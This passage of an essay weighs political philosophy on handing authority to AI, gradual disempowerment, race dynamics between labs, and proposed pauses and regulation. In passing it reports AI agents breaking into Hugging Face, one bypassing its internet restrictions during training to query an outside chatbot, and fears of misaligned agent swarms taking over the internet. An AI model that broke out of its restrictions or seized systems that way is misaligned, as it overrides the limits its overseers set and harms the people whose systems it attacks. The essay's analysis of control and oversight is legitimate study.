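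A defender of permanent machine rule can answer that Torvald's mood might change, whereas an aligned system could be designed so that it is unable to act against people's interests. This is quite a strong reply under Pettit's 1997 definition, by which power isn't arbitrary if something forces its holder to follow the interests and ideas of the people it affects. Good engineering might do that. By *On the People's Terms* (2012), however, Pettit was asking whether those people control the power. Even a perfectly aligned system would fail that test if engineers had made it unchangeable in 2040, because nobody alive in 2140 would control it. The later version of the theory is more convincing about the drinker, because his sister might follow his interests faithfully for thirty years and still have no right to keep the key.

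Thomas Simpson argued in 2017 that nobody could ever be free in Pettit's sense. In a town of 1,000 people, any 700 could band together and enslave the other 300. If the ability to do this makes them masters, everybody already has masters, and an AI ruler would take away no freedom of this kind. Pettit's defenders can say that the 700 would first have to organise, and that many would refuse to join. A single AI system that controls the police and the power supply could act without recruiting anyone.

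Dean Ball makes this difference central to his politics. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026), the post that launched his team's blog at OpenAI in August, he argues, like Alexander, that rulers have always needed many people to cooperate, including the taxpayers who fund the state. If machines handled enforcement and data centres supplied the revenue, a state could do without most people's consent, and citizens could lose their power while still voting. Ball borrows James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written guarantees with nothing to enforce them. On this view, a constitutional right to dismiss an AI government would be worth little unless people also kept something the government needed. Ball wants a balance of power in which no person, company or small group can dominate the rest, which would restrain OpenAI too.

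Permanent rule by AI would also take away people's chance to reverse decisions that went against them. Suppose a government floods a valley for a reservoir over the objections of the farmers who live there. In a democracy, the farmers can campaign against the next dam and vote out the people who built this one. Zhou argues that a permanent peace among conflicting wills means permanent losers, who are right to reject it. He also denies that perfect alignment is possible, because no person or group has a single will for a machine to follow. Someone who thinks perfect alignment is possible can still accept his argument about permanent losers.

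### Understanding a decision well enough to contest it

In "The Threat of Algocracy" (2016), the legal philosopher John Danaher adapts Estlund's objection to rule by experts. Algocracy is his word for government that relies on algorithms to make or structure public decisions. He argues that a public decision is legitimate only if the procedure behind it leaves room for the people it affects to take part and to understand its reasons. Algorithms are becoming too complex to leave that room, so a government that relies on them may lose legitimacy even if it decides well.

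Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how understanding a system helps people challenge its decisions. From the mid-2010s, the government used a program to look for welfare recipients who had claimed too much. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. A student who earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, and claimed benefits only in the second, would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing, and would get a bill. Once people knew the method, they could see the mistake. Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court, and in 2019 the government conceded that the debt was unlawful. The next year it agreed to refund about 470,000 debts.

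Robodebt decided badly, so it doesn't test the case in which machines decide better. A hypothetical successor might weigh 4,000 facts about each claimant in a way nobody can follow, and get 99.9 per cent of a million claims right, wronging 1,000 people. Caseworkers who got 95 per cent right would wrong 50,000, but those people could read the reasons and appeal. If 60 per cent of them succeeded, 20,000 would still be wronged, twenty times as many as under the machine with no appeals at all. If contesting decisions were useful only for correcting errors, the government should choose the machine.

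Danaher's argument therefore requires that being able to contest a decision matters for its own sake. One could argue that the state owes a woman who loses her income reasons she can assess, because she is an adult with a view of her own. That has some force, but it is hard to tell 19,000 people that they must lose money they were entitled to so that everyone gets reasons.

A government might avoid the choice by letting the machine decide first and a human tribunal hear appeals. The tribunal wouldn't have to work through the machine's 4,000 facts. It could look at the woman's payslips and judge her claim afresh. This would raise accuracy only if most of the tribunal's reversals were right, but she would still get a hearing and reasons from someone she could question.

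Danaher considers two broad responses and doubts both. Governments could resist by keeping algorithms out of public decisions, but they would lose whatever the algorithms do better. Or they could accommodate the algorithms and look for ways to keep people involved. People could review the output, though reviewers can't keep up once they no longer understand the systems. Drugs or implants might improve human minds, but that is a long way off, and the first people to benefit could become an elite themselves. Citizens could use surveillance on those who govern them, but this would give them more data without helping them understand it. He also doubts that partnering each person with their own software would solve the problem. He ends pessimistically, expecting either response to make societies sacrifice other things they value.

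Partnership looks more promising than it did in 2016, because a claimant can now ask a chatbot to draft her appeal and look for weak points in the ruling. She would be trusting the chatbot much as a client who doesn't know the law trusts her lawyer. But if the chatbot ran on the same model as the welfare system, it would lack a lawyer's independence and might miss the system's errors.

Contesting a ruler can also be dangerous, so people have often done it anonymously. Madison, for example, published his line about parchment barriers under the name Publius. Zhou reports that Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model, can often identify him as the author of his unpublished essays, and can even recognise him from ten or twelve of his messages to Claude. He has published a lot, so an ordinary claimant would be harder to recognise. But people would be wary of criticising a government that could identify them,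 even if it treated its critics gently. One of Ball's principles is that free expression requires anonymity and that people should be able to use AI anonymously in many settings.

### What it is worth to be able to reverse a decision

The judgment that a machine decides better rests on present evidence, and people may learn something new. Suppose a country must settle who governs it for two periods of twenty years. Human government produces a result worth 90 in each period. The machine produces 100, but there is a 10 per cent chance that its builders gave it subtly wrong values, which would do no harm in the first period but would cut the result to 20 in the second. Between the periods, everyone finds out whether the machine's values are wrong.

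| Who governs | First period | Second period, values right (90%) | Second period, values wrong (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Machine, irrevocably | 100 | 100 | 20 | 192 |
| Machine, while people can dismiss it | 100 | 100 | 90 | 199 |

The example doesn't assume that machines govern badly, since even irrevocable machine rule beats human rule. Machine rule that people can end is better still, by 7, because in one case in ten people dismiss the machine and get 90 instead of 20 (0.1 × (90 − 20) = 7). The country should therefore be willing to give up as much as 7 to keep that power, for instance by training officials it hopes never to need.

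The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the general principle in 1974 for a choice between preserving wild land and building on it. If people expect to learn more later, they should require a larger expected benefit from a choice they can't undo than from one they can. In the example, the power to dismiss the machine has value only if people can learn something between the periods.

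The example also assumes that people never misjudge the machine. Suppose they recognise only half of the bad machines and wrongly dismiss one good machine in five. The gain falls to 0.1 × 0.5 × 70 = 3.5, and the mistaken dismissals subtract 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8, which leaves 1.7. If they dismissed two good machines in five, the power would do more harm than good. A wide comprehension gap can therefore remove most of the value of being able to reverse a decision, unless people find a way to check what they can't follow.

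Whoever holds the power of dismissal might also abuse it. In the original example, if a would-be dictator had more than about a 7 per cent chance of capturing the power and reducing the second period's result to nothing, the country would do better without the power. Alexander wants to put the loyalty of AI soldiers beyond any government's reach to guard against a similar danger.

People can be wrong about values as well as facts. The American constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. It also bars any amendment that would deprive a state of its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, so Wyoming, with fewer than 600,000 people, still has as many senators as California, with about 39 million. Germany's Basic Law of 1949 is a counterexample. It forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy or the protection of human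 dignity, and few Germans regret that. But the German clause protects people's power to govern themselves, whereas an irrevocable handover to AI would end that power.

Anthropic says in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 that it expects to let AI systems do more by themselves as trust in them grows, but that granting them irrevocable forms of high-stakes power is a substantially further step. It says such decisions warrant "extreme caution" and that it wants to avoid making them now wherever possible. This leaves open whether to grant such power later, and the constitution doesn't give anyone outside Anthropic the right to decide. The document also describes Claude's acceptance of human oversight as a bet that people will, on the whole, make good use of their power to correct AI. In the example's terms, the bet is that they will recognise bad machines often enough and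 seldom dismiss good ones.

### Ball's human chauvinism

Dean Ball's "The Silent Consensus", which OpenAI published in November, describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts, invest its money and make its goods. They do all this better than competing firms in which people work with AI. Human managers would only slow the company down, so its owners would have a strong reason to hand control to the AI systems. If firms everywhere did the same, markets might come to serve what machines demand as much as what people want. Ball allows that people might benefit enormously if the machines held them in high regard. Alternatively, a few people might hold extraordinary power over everyone else, or everyone might become powerless. He objects to all these outcomes because in each one humans stop directing the world.

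According to The Harvard Salient, he argued in his Harvard lecture that humanity's history of building societies justifies its continued control. In his view, AI systems may join the conversation, but it remains a human one. He calls this attitude "human chauvinism".

The appeal to history is a weak argument for authority. Nobody alive built Rome or wrote Magna Carta, and an immigrant has the same claim to vote as someone whose ancestors founded the town. Ball could make a stronger case with Pettit's argument that people should control their government because they have to live under it. But he would then have to give up some of the chauvinism, since an AI system with interests of its own would have to live under the government too.

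The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that Ball conceded he could be wrong. If autonomous companies began to outcompete human ones, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". According to a hostile account in the Salient, he wants developers to stop building the most dangerous kinds of system, and prefers agreements and incentives because direct regulation might drive the work underground. The Salient論 argues that this would give companies like his a monopoly. Ball's vision of people using AI to ask bolder questions, with each becoming "a man expanded", is attractive, but it doesn't specify who would hold which powers.

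### Who agreed to build it

In "Handing over humanity", Ruxandra Teslo asks what democracy would mean after a handover, and where the consent of most of humanity comes into the plan. She describes people surviving as the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide. An AI builder she met thought this much better than what he feared most, which was that everyone might die. She writes that in San Francisco it seems almost indulgent to ask for more than survival. The comparison justifies a handover only if extinction and a handover are the only options, and she thinks the public should be helping to find others. She doesn't treat the builders' beliefs as a forecast, because people close to a technology aren't especially good at predicting its effects on society.

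Other critics say that nobody agreed to the building of such systems in the first place. Obsolete, the newsletter that criticised Anthropic's public consultation, argues that a democratic process would begin by deciding whether to build a general substitute for human labour, and that no public would say yes. It offers the analogy of an entrepreneur who was first to develop nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* (Torres, 2026) accuses AI companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent, and Zhou states, "I do not consent." In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State (w/ Jill Lepore)*, a podcast interview with Chris Hedges, the historian Jill Lepore says companies should not be free to run such a risky technology without public oversight.

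Several heads of AI companies have said that their own products could kill everyone. The inventors of the printing press and the internet didn't think that about theirs, which is one answer to people who defend AI development by pointing out that nobody voted for those technologies either. A defender might reply that voters have tacitly consented by electing governments that could ban the work and haven't. David Hume mocked a similar argument in 1748. He compared it to claiming that a man had freely accepted a captain's authority by staying on board, when someone had carried him onto the ship asleep and he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

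Hume also concluded that hardly any government had ever rested on real consent, which counts against the critics. If any one person could veto a decision, nobody could build a dam or pass a tax. The objection works better as a demand for a collective say, through a legislature or a referendum, before a company does something that nobody can undo. Obsolete likewise objects to a few technologists making a permanent choice for everybody. It accepts that letting machines take control may make sense where they get people what everyone prefers, and that unaided human surgery might one day be unethical.

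In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against superintelligence, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It reported that 64 per cent thought superhuman AI should be developed either never or not until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute has an interest in the result, and few respondents had probably thought much about superhuman AI before. Even so, the wording of the questions alone would be unlikely to produce so large a majority.

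### Which decisions people would let AI make

In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in a list of activities. About three quarters would give it at least a small role in forecasting the weather, and 66 per cent would do so in developing new medicines. But about 60 per cent wanted it to have no role in decisions about how to govern the country, and 73 per cent wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. Since a small role could be limited to advice, people who want AI to have no role in governing are stricter than Estlund or Pettit, whose arguments would allow a government to consult any machine.

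People also hesitate to let AI decide to kill. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 American adults in August 2025, 48 per cent said the government should never use AI to determine the target of a military strike, 24 per cent would allow it, and the rest were unsure.

Distrust of politicians can make people more willing to give authority to machines. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in eleven countries, most of them European, about replacing some national legislators with an AI system that had access to citizens' data. Among the Europeans, 51 per cent were in favour, including two thirds of Spaniards, though 69 per cent of Britons were opposed. The survey took place before the release of ChatGPT, when few respondents had ever used a system that could hold a conversation.

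Support for keeping the power to stop a system is much broader. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a survey of 3,513 British adults in March 2025, in which 88 per cent thought it important that the government or regulators be able to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm.

All these polls were taken before July 2026, when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and opinion may have hardened since. They also didn't ask people to suppose that the machine decides better, so they don't separate people who want to keep AI out of government because they expect it to govern badly from people who object to having a master at all. Only the first group could change their minds as AI improves.

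## Whether the transfer of control is inevitable

Most people in those polls want to keep some power over machines, but that may not be possible. People who call a handover inevitable can mean three things. They may mean that it will happen whatever anyone does. They may mean that no single person, company or country can prevent it, just as no single boat can save a fishing ground from overfishing. Or they may mean that preventing it would require too great a sacrifice, as banning cars to end road deaths would.

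People have no choice about an eclipse, but they do have choices in the other two cases. The owner of one fishing boat can campaign for a quota that binds every boat, and a country can weigh what it would lose by giving up cars against what it would save. Teslo quotes a builder who could see no alternative to rule by a benevolent AI, and the builder might have meant any of these three kinds of inevitability.

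### Dependence without a decision

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He quoted a long passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Joy had not realized until he turned the page that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, who killed three people with homemade bombs between 1978 and 1995. Joy condemned the murders but thought the passage's reasoning deserved an answer.

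In the passage, machines gain power without seizing it and without anyone deciding to give it to them. People let machines make more of their decisions because the results are better. Meanwhile, society becomes so complicated that people could no longer make the necessary decisions well. By then they depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide". The argument concerns a whole society, so it could hold even if no individual doctor or pilot ever trusted a machine more than its record justified.

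Kaczynski wrote that this drift might easily happen, but he didn't present it as certain. Joy didn't think it was inevitable. He wanted scientists and governments to give up research into the most dangerous technologies, and pointed out that the United States had already renounced biological weapons.

Kaczynski's argument is weakest where it moves from dependence to control. New Yorkers would be in serious danger after a few weeks without electricity, but the power grid doesn't govern the city. Engineers can replace one power station while the others keep running, and regulators can change the rules for all of them. A city that depended on AI systems could also replace them one at a time, if it had more than one supplier and somebody who could tell whether the new system was better. Kaczynski's conclusion follows only if people can neither switch the machines off nor redirect them, which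 is more likely when people understand little of how the machines work.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give the argument its modern form. They make six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
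3. If AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where a system already rewards harming people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Damage to one system spreads to the others.
6. If all of them drift away from what people want, people could end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

The second claim matters most, because people seldom notice an influence they have always had. In the United States, pay for work is about 60 per cent of national income, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. A teacher can buy coffee because growers, shippers and café staff want her money, and she has money because other people need her teaching. If AI did all these jobs, including hers, she would have no wages, and the café would have no reason to serve her unless she owned shares or the state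 gave her an income.

The government may not step in to help her, because the three systems reinforce one another. A company that replaces its staff with AI has more money to spend on lobbying and on persuading the public that the change is good. As Ball also argues, a government that lives on taxes from AI profits can ignore its citizens more easily. AI also gives that government new ways to influence what people believe, which makes it harder for citizens to organise. The company then meets less resistance when it replaces more staff. People normally use politics to correct the economy and public opinion to correct politics, but all three would be changing in the same direction.

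Several pressures start the process. One is the competition Ball describes, in which human managers slow a firm down. An employer can copy an AI system in minutes, whereas a person takes years to train. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people, but not for software. And people stop training for work that they expect machines to take over, which increases the need to replace them. The cuts in mathematics doctorates that Park reported may be an early example of this.

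Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In the milder one, people stay rich through shares or state payments but direct less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. The milder outcome would be easy to miss because output and incomes would both be rising.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied online when the paper appeared. He doubted that this would happen if developers could align individual AI systems with their users' intentions at little extra cost. He was more worried that a few people would use AI to seize power. His doubt is reasonable, because a shareholder with a loyal and very capable adviser could ask the adviser whether she was losing control of her company and what to do about it.

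But the adviser might tell her that keeping human managers would cost her 1 per cent of her returns a year, and that her vote alone wouldn't change anything. She and a million other shareholders could each decide to let the others pay. The company would then lose its human managers even though every adviser had served its client faithfully. Alignment would prevent this only if the advisers also helped their clients reach a binding agreement, which very capable systems might be good at.

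Oil states offer a partial test of the claim about governments. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969 and has remained one, although oil money made its government less dependent on taxpayers. Saudi Arabia's royal family has used oil money to rule without national elections. Institutions can evidently survive such money if they are strong before it arrives. However, Norwegians still staff their country's army, police and ministries, while Kulveit and colleagues describe a country whose citizens would no longer do those jobs.

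They add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. That is alarming, but it doesn't show that no plan is possible. In their account, people who resist lose out to people who don't. This explains why people fail when they resist alone, but it leaves open what they could do together.

### A game between two firms

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to keep human review of what their AI systems do. Review makes a firm slower but prevents accidents that would hurt both. The table gives A's profit first and then B's.

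| | B keeps review | B drops review |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps review** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A drops review** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A earns more by dropping review whether B keeps it (4 instead of 3) or drops it (2 instead of 1). The same is true for B, so both drop review and earn 2, although each would earn 3 if both kept it. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Suppose a regulator fines any firm that drops review. Dropping it always gains a firm exactly 1, so a fine above 1 reverses the choice if it is certain to be imposed. With a fine of 1.5, a firm whose rival keeps review earns 2.5 by dropping it and 3 by keeping it. If the rival drops review, the firm earns 0.5 by dropping it and 1 by keeping it. Both firms therefore keep review, pay no fine, and earn 3 each. If inspectors catch only one offender in four, the fine has to be above 4. Neither firm could have preserved human review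 alone, but the rule preserves it and leaves both better off. A company may therefore be sincere when it asks for regulation while racing its rivals.

Firms that compete repeatedly can sometimes keep review without a regulator. Suppose each keeps review until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. Let *c* be the chance that each round is followed by another. A firm that keeps review expects to earn 3/(1 − *c*) in total. A firm that drops it earns 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*c*/(1 − *c*). A firm earns more by keeping review if *c* is above one half. When *c* is 0.9, the totals are 30 and 22, but when *c* is 0.4, they are 5 and about 5.3. This restraint requires that firms can see what their rivals do and expect to go on competing. It breaks down if one of them thinks it could win outright by briefly moving faster than the others.

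The payoffs are assumptions too. If customers abandoned a firm after its unreviewed systems failed, a firm that dropped review alone might earn only 2.5. Each firm would then make the same choice it expected the other to make. A firm that believed a handover was inevitable would therefore drop review and help bring the handover about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive claims that he can change the payoffs in this way (Amodei, 2026). He describes a "Race to the Top" in which careful companies attract better staff. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. His own account is the only evidence, but the mechanism is plausible as long as skilled people are scarce and care about safety.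 It would weaken if AI did most of the research. He also concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

### When competition dictates technology

Some people think that the future is already determined. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that builds software for training AI systems to do people's jobs. In their 2025 essay "The Future of AI Is Already Written", they compare humanity to a stream running down a valley rather than a captain steering a ship. They point out that inventors have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, and that civilisations with no contact developed many of the same things. They conclude that AI will automate the whole economy, because systems that replace workers will outcompete tools that only assist them, and that people can hasten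 or delay this but not prevent it. The founders would profit if they were right, and would find it easier to recruit if people believed them.

The essay's evidence is good on invention but much weaker on how people use what they invent. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so somebody would surely have invented it. But private companies ran the telephone network in America, while in Britain the Post Office took over almost the whole network in 1912. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France gets about two thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. Handing decisions to AI is a choice about who holds authority, so it is more like deciding who owns a telephone network than like inventing the telephone. The essay is also about jobs, and an economy could automate every job and still have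 a parliament that could change the law.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe argued in "On Technological Determinism" (2015) that technology constrains people most where military or economic competition is intense. Groups that adopt a more powerful technology defeat the others or force them to copy it, so over a long period it looks as if nobody had a choice. Where competition is weak, people's values have more influence.

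Japan's history fits this account. Its rulers restricted gun-making for over two centuries while no foreign power seriously threatened them. After American warships forced the country to open its ports in the 1850s, it acquired a modern army and navy within a few decades. In Dafoe's account, competition can leave a single country with no real alternative, but rivals regain some choice if they limit their competition. Countries are therefore more likely to hand control to AI where doing so brings a large advantage, rivals are hostile and nobody can verify an agreement.

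### Cloning and nuclear weapons

Human cloning is a common example of successful restraint, since nobody has credibly shown that a cloned person exists. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. Many countries then banned the cloning of babies, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration against human cloning. In 2018 Chinese scientists announced that they had cloned two monkeys by a method similar to the one used for Dolly, so biology is probably no longer the main obstacle.

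The ban on human cloning has held, which refutes the claim that people always do whatever technology makes possible. But it is weak evidence about AI. Very few people were tempted to break the ban, because hardly anyone gains from cloning a person. Infertile couples have other ways of having children, and a country with clones would have no advantage over its neighbours for twenty years, if ever.

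Nuclear weapons are a harder test, since the rivals are armed and suspicious. On 16 November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that people should maintain control over the decision to use them. The statement provides for no inspections or penalties. But neither country needs them much, because a government that let software launch its missiles would risk starting a war by mistake and would gain at most a few minutes. Keeping human control is therefore the better move in the game, whatever the other side does. Even the Soviet Union, which built a system in the 1980s to order a counterattack if its leaders were dead, reportedly left the last step to a few officers in a bunker.

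Promises without inspection have failed when breaking them offered an advantage. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Limits on AI research are more like that treaty than like the Lima statement, because a company or country that broke them could gain a great deal and might hide the breach.

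### Companies that stopped by themselves

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge in its safety policy to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The game predicts this behavior from a firm when no rule binds its rivals. By June Anthropic wanted AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began to build their own successors, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a programmer's personal blog, dismisses this proposal as "a pledge that never has to be kept", arguing that some rival will always refuse.

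OpenAI, however, paused more than once without waiting for anyone else. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September, an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, and Reuters relayed a report that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

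These pauses refute the strongest form of the competitive argument, that a company cannot survive stopping for even a few weeks. But each pause followed an incident that had embarrassed OpenAI and could have exposed it to lawsuits, so OpenAI had some self-interest in stopping. It also decided for itself when to start again. By 3 December, Mowshowitz was describing GPT-6.2 Astra as the latest frontier model. Airlines ground a type of aircraft after a crash for similar reasons, and this has never stopped air travel from growing.

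### AI's share of AI research

A lead in AI may soon become more valuable, which would make restraint harder. In *recursive self-improvement*, AI systems build better AI systems, which build better ones in turn. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how close Anthropic was to this. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main finding that, since October 2025, the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in computing power for training had not caused it. People still controlled the research and used the models mainly as assistants, but METR saw signs that models would soon contribute more on their own.

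Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. Such estimates are unreliable. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had slowed them by 19 per cent. Still, a twelvefold gain on some tasks is compatible with a doubling overall. If staff did half the work of building a model 12 times as fast and the other half at the old speed, the whole job would go about 1.85 times as fast (1/(0.5 + 0.5/12)).

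Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He adds that well-informed people have been underestimating the pace, since Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But he doesn't treat the extrapolated outcome as inevitable, because estimates can be wrong, and governments could stop the companies or the companies could stop themselves.

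Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the cuts in a post printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing the causes of the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He may well be right, and this is a serious problem for any agreement. Rivals will trust a limit only if somebody can verify it, and a verifier needs some details that a competitor would copy.

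Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities, but it has proved hard to tell whether the company has crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 9 November the company said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, had probably not crossed it. The next day, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But a limit is hard to enforce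 if the company it binds decides what to measure and when.

Anthropic had already said in an earlier version of the same filing that it did not expect unsupervised model-building by Claude to be safe, and Amodei repeated this on 25 November. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* adds that the company was considering a change to its safety policy to preserve human control of that work. The company also admitted that it had not always noticed a sharp acceleration right away. The statement about Claude is a judgement about present risk, not a promise. Like the Lima statement, it involves giving up something the company already believes would hurt it. It doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a competitor let its models build their successors and pulled ahead without an accident.

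### Slowing down together

By September, Amodei (2026) wanted the whole industry to slow down, and he gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. AI was speeding up its own development, and a swarm of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have been pointless because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn from them how dangerous models behave. With current models, he thought, an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

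He proposed three steps. Companies would give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common limits, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. That was sensible, since a company gives up little by letting evaluators in and others can then verify any later promise, whereas a company that slows down alone could lose the lead. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, and that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it.

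In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race is dangerous but disagrees about who should end it, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. He argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because the direction of technology depends on where the money is, and regulation changes that. This regulation corresponds to the fine in the game.

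Amodei had largely come to agree with this by 30 November, when he published the sequel. He proposed a law that would apply only to the most advanced developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* summarises its main parts. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and regulators could block training, internal use or release. Except for safety work, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. An agency would also set capability levels that no company could pass unless its safety measures improved to match, though Amodei suggested no figures. He wanted compliance to be compulsory, as in aviation and medicine, because one company that refused could endanger everybody.

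Until such a law exists, Anthropic will wait 14 days. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems. Smaller research projects continue during the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

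Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughable. He had earlier compared Amodei to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop, and he now thinks 85 would have been a fairer figure than 50. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of Claude separate the take-off of self-improvement from the dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would then total 84 days, whereas waits of 60 to 90 days would total 360 to 540, which is at least close to the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using the previous model while they waited.

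techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one. The company had already mentioned the delay in its October prospectus, as a risk to its competitive position. The embedded evaluators could in principle confirm the dates, but only if Anthropic lets them publish what they find. The same post recalls Amodei's claim that Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and lost a large part of a lead of several months. If so, the company has accepted real costs, but as the leader it could afford them. A company that is four months ahead can wait six weeks and keep most of its lead, while a company that is one month ahead would fall behind. Anthropic's restraint is therefore consistent with its February policy, and may last only as long as its lead does.

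Other critics want a halt. On 18 November the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group behind the superintelligence survey, published *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Amodei replies that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits and that he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts this optimism instead of arguing for it.

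The claim that a pause is undesirable depends on how the harm from delay compares with the reduction in risk. About 60 million people die each year. If AI could eventually prevent half of those deaths, each year's delay would mean 30 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the risk of a disaster that killed all 8 billion people by more than 0.375 percentage points (30 million ÷ 8 billion). If Amodei is right that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, the benefits of AI are a weak argument against a pause of that length. They would be a much better argument against a permanent ban.

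The remaining claim, that a pause is infeasible, rests largely on competition with China. That competition is a good reason to think America can't safely stop alone for long, but it doesn't show that the two countries couldn't stop together. Amodei himself wants them to coordinate on safety. He also wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. This would protect the American lead that he thinks makes it possible to slow down, but it gives the Chinese government a reason to suspect that any joint limit is meant to keep China behind. In September the two governments agreed to set up a hotline to warn each other of AI accidents, but it doesn't require either to slow down.

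## What human displacement of other species shows

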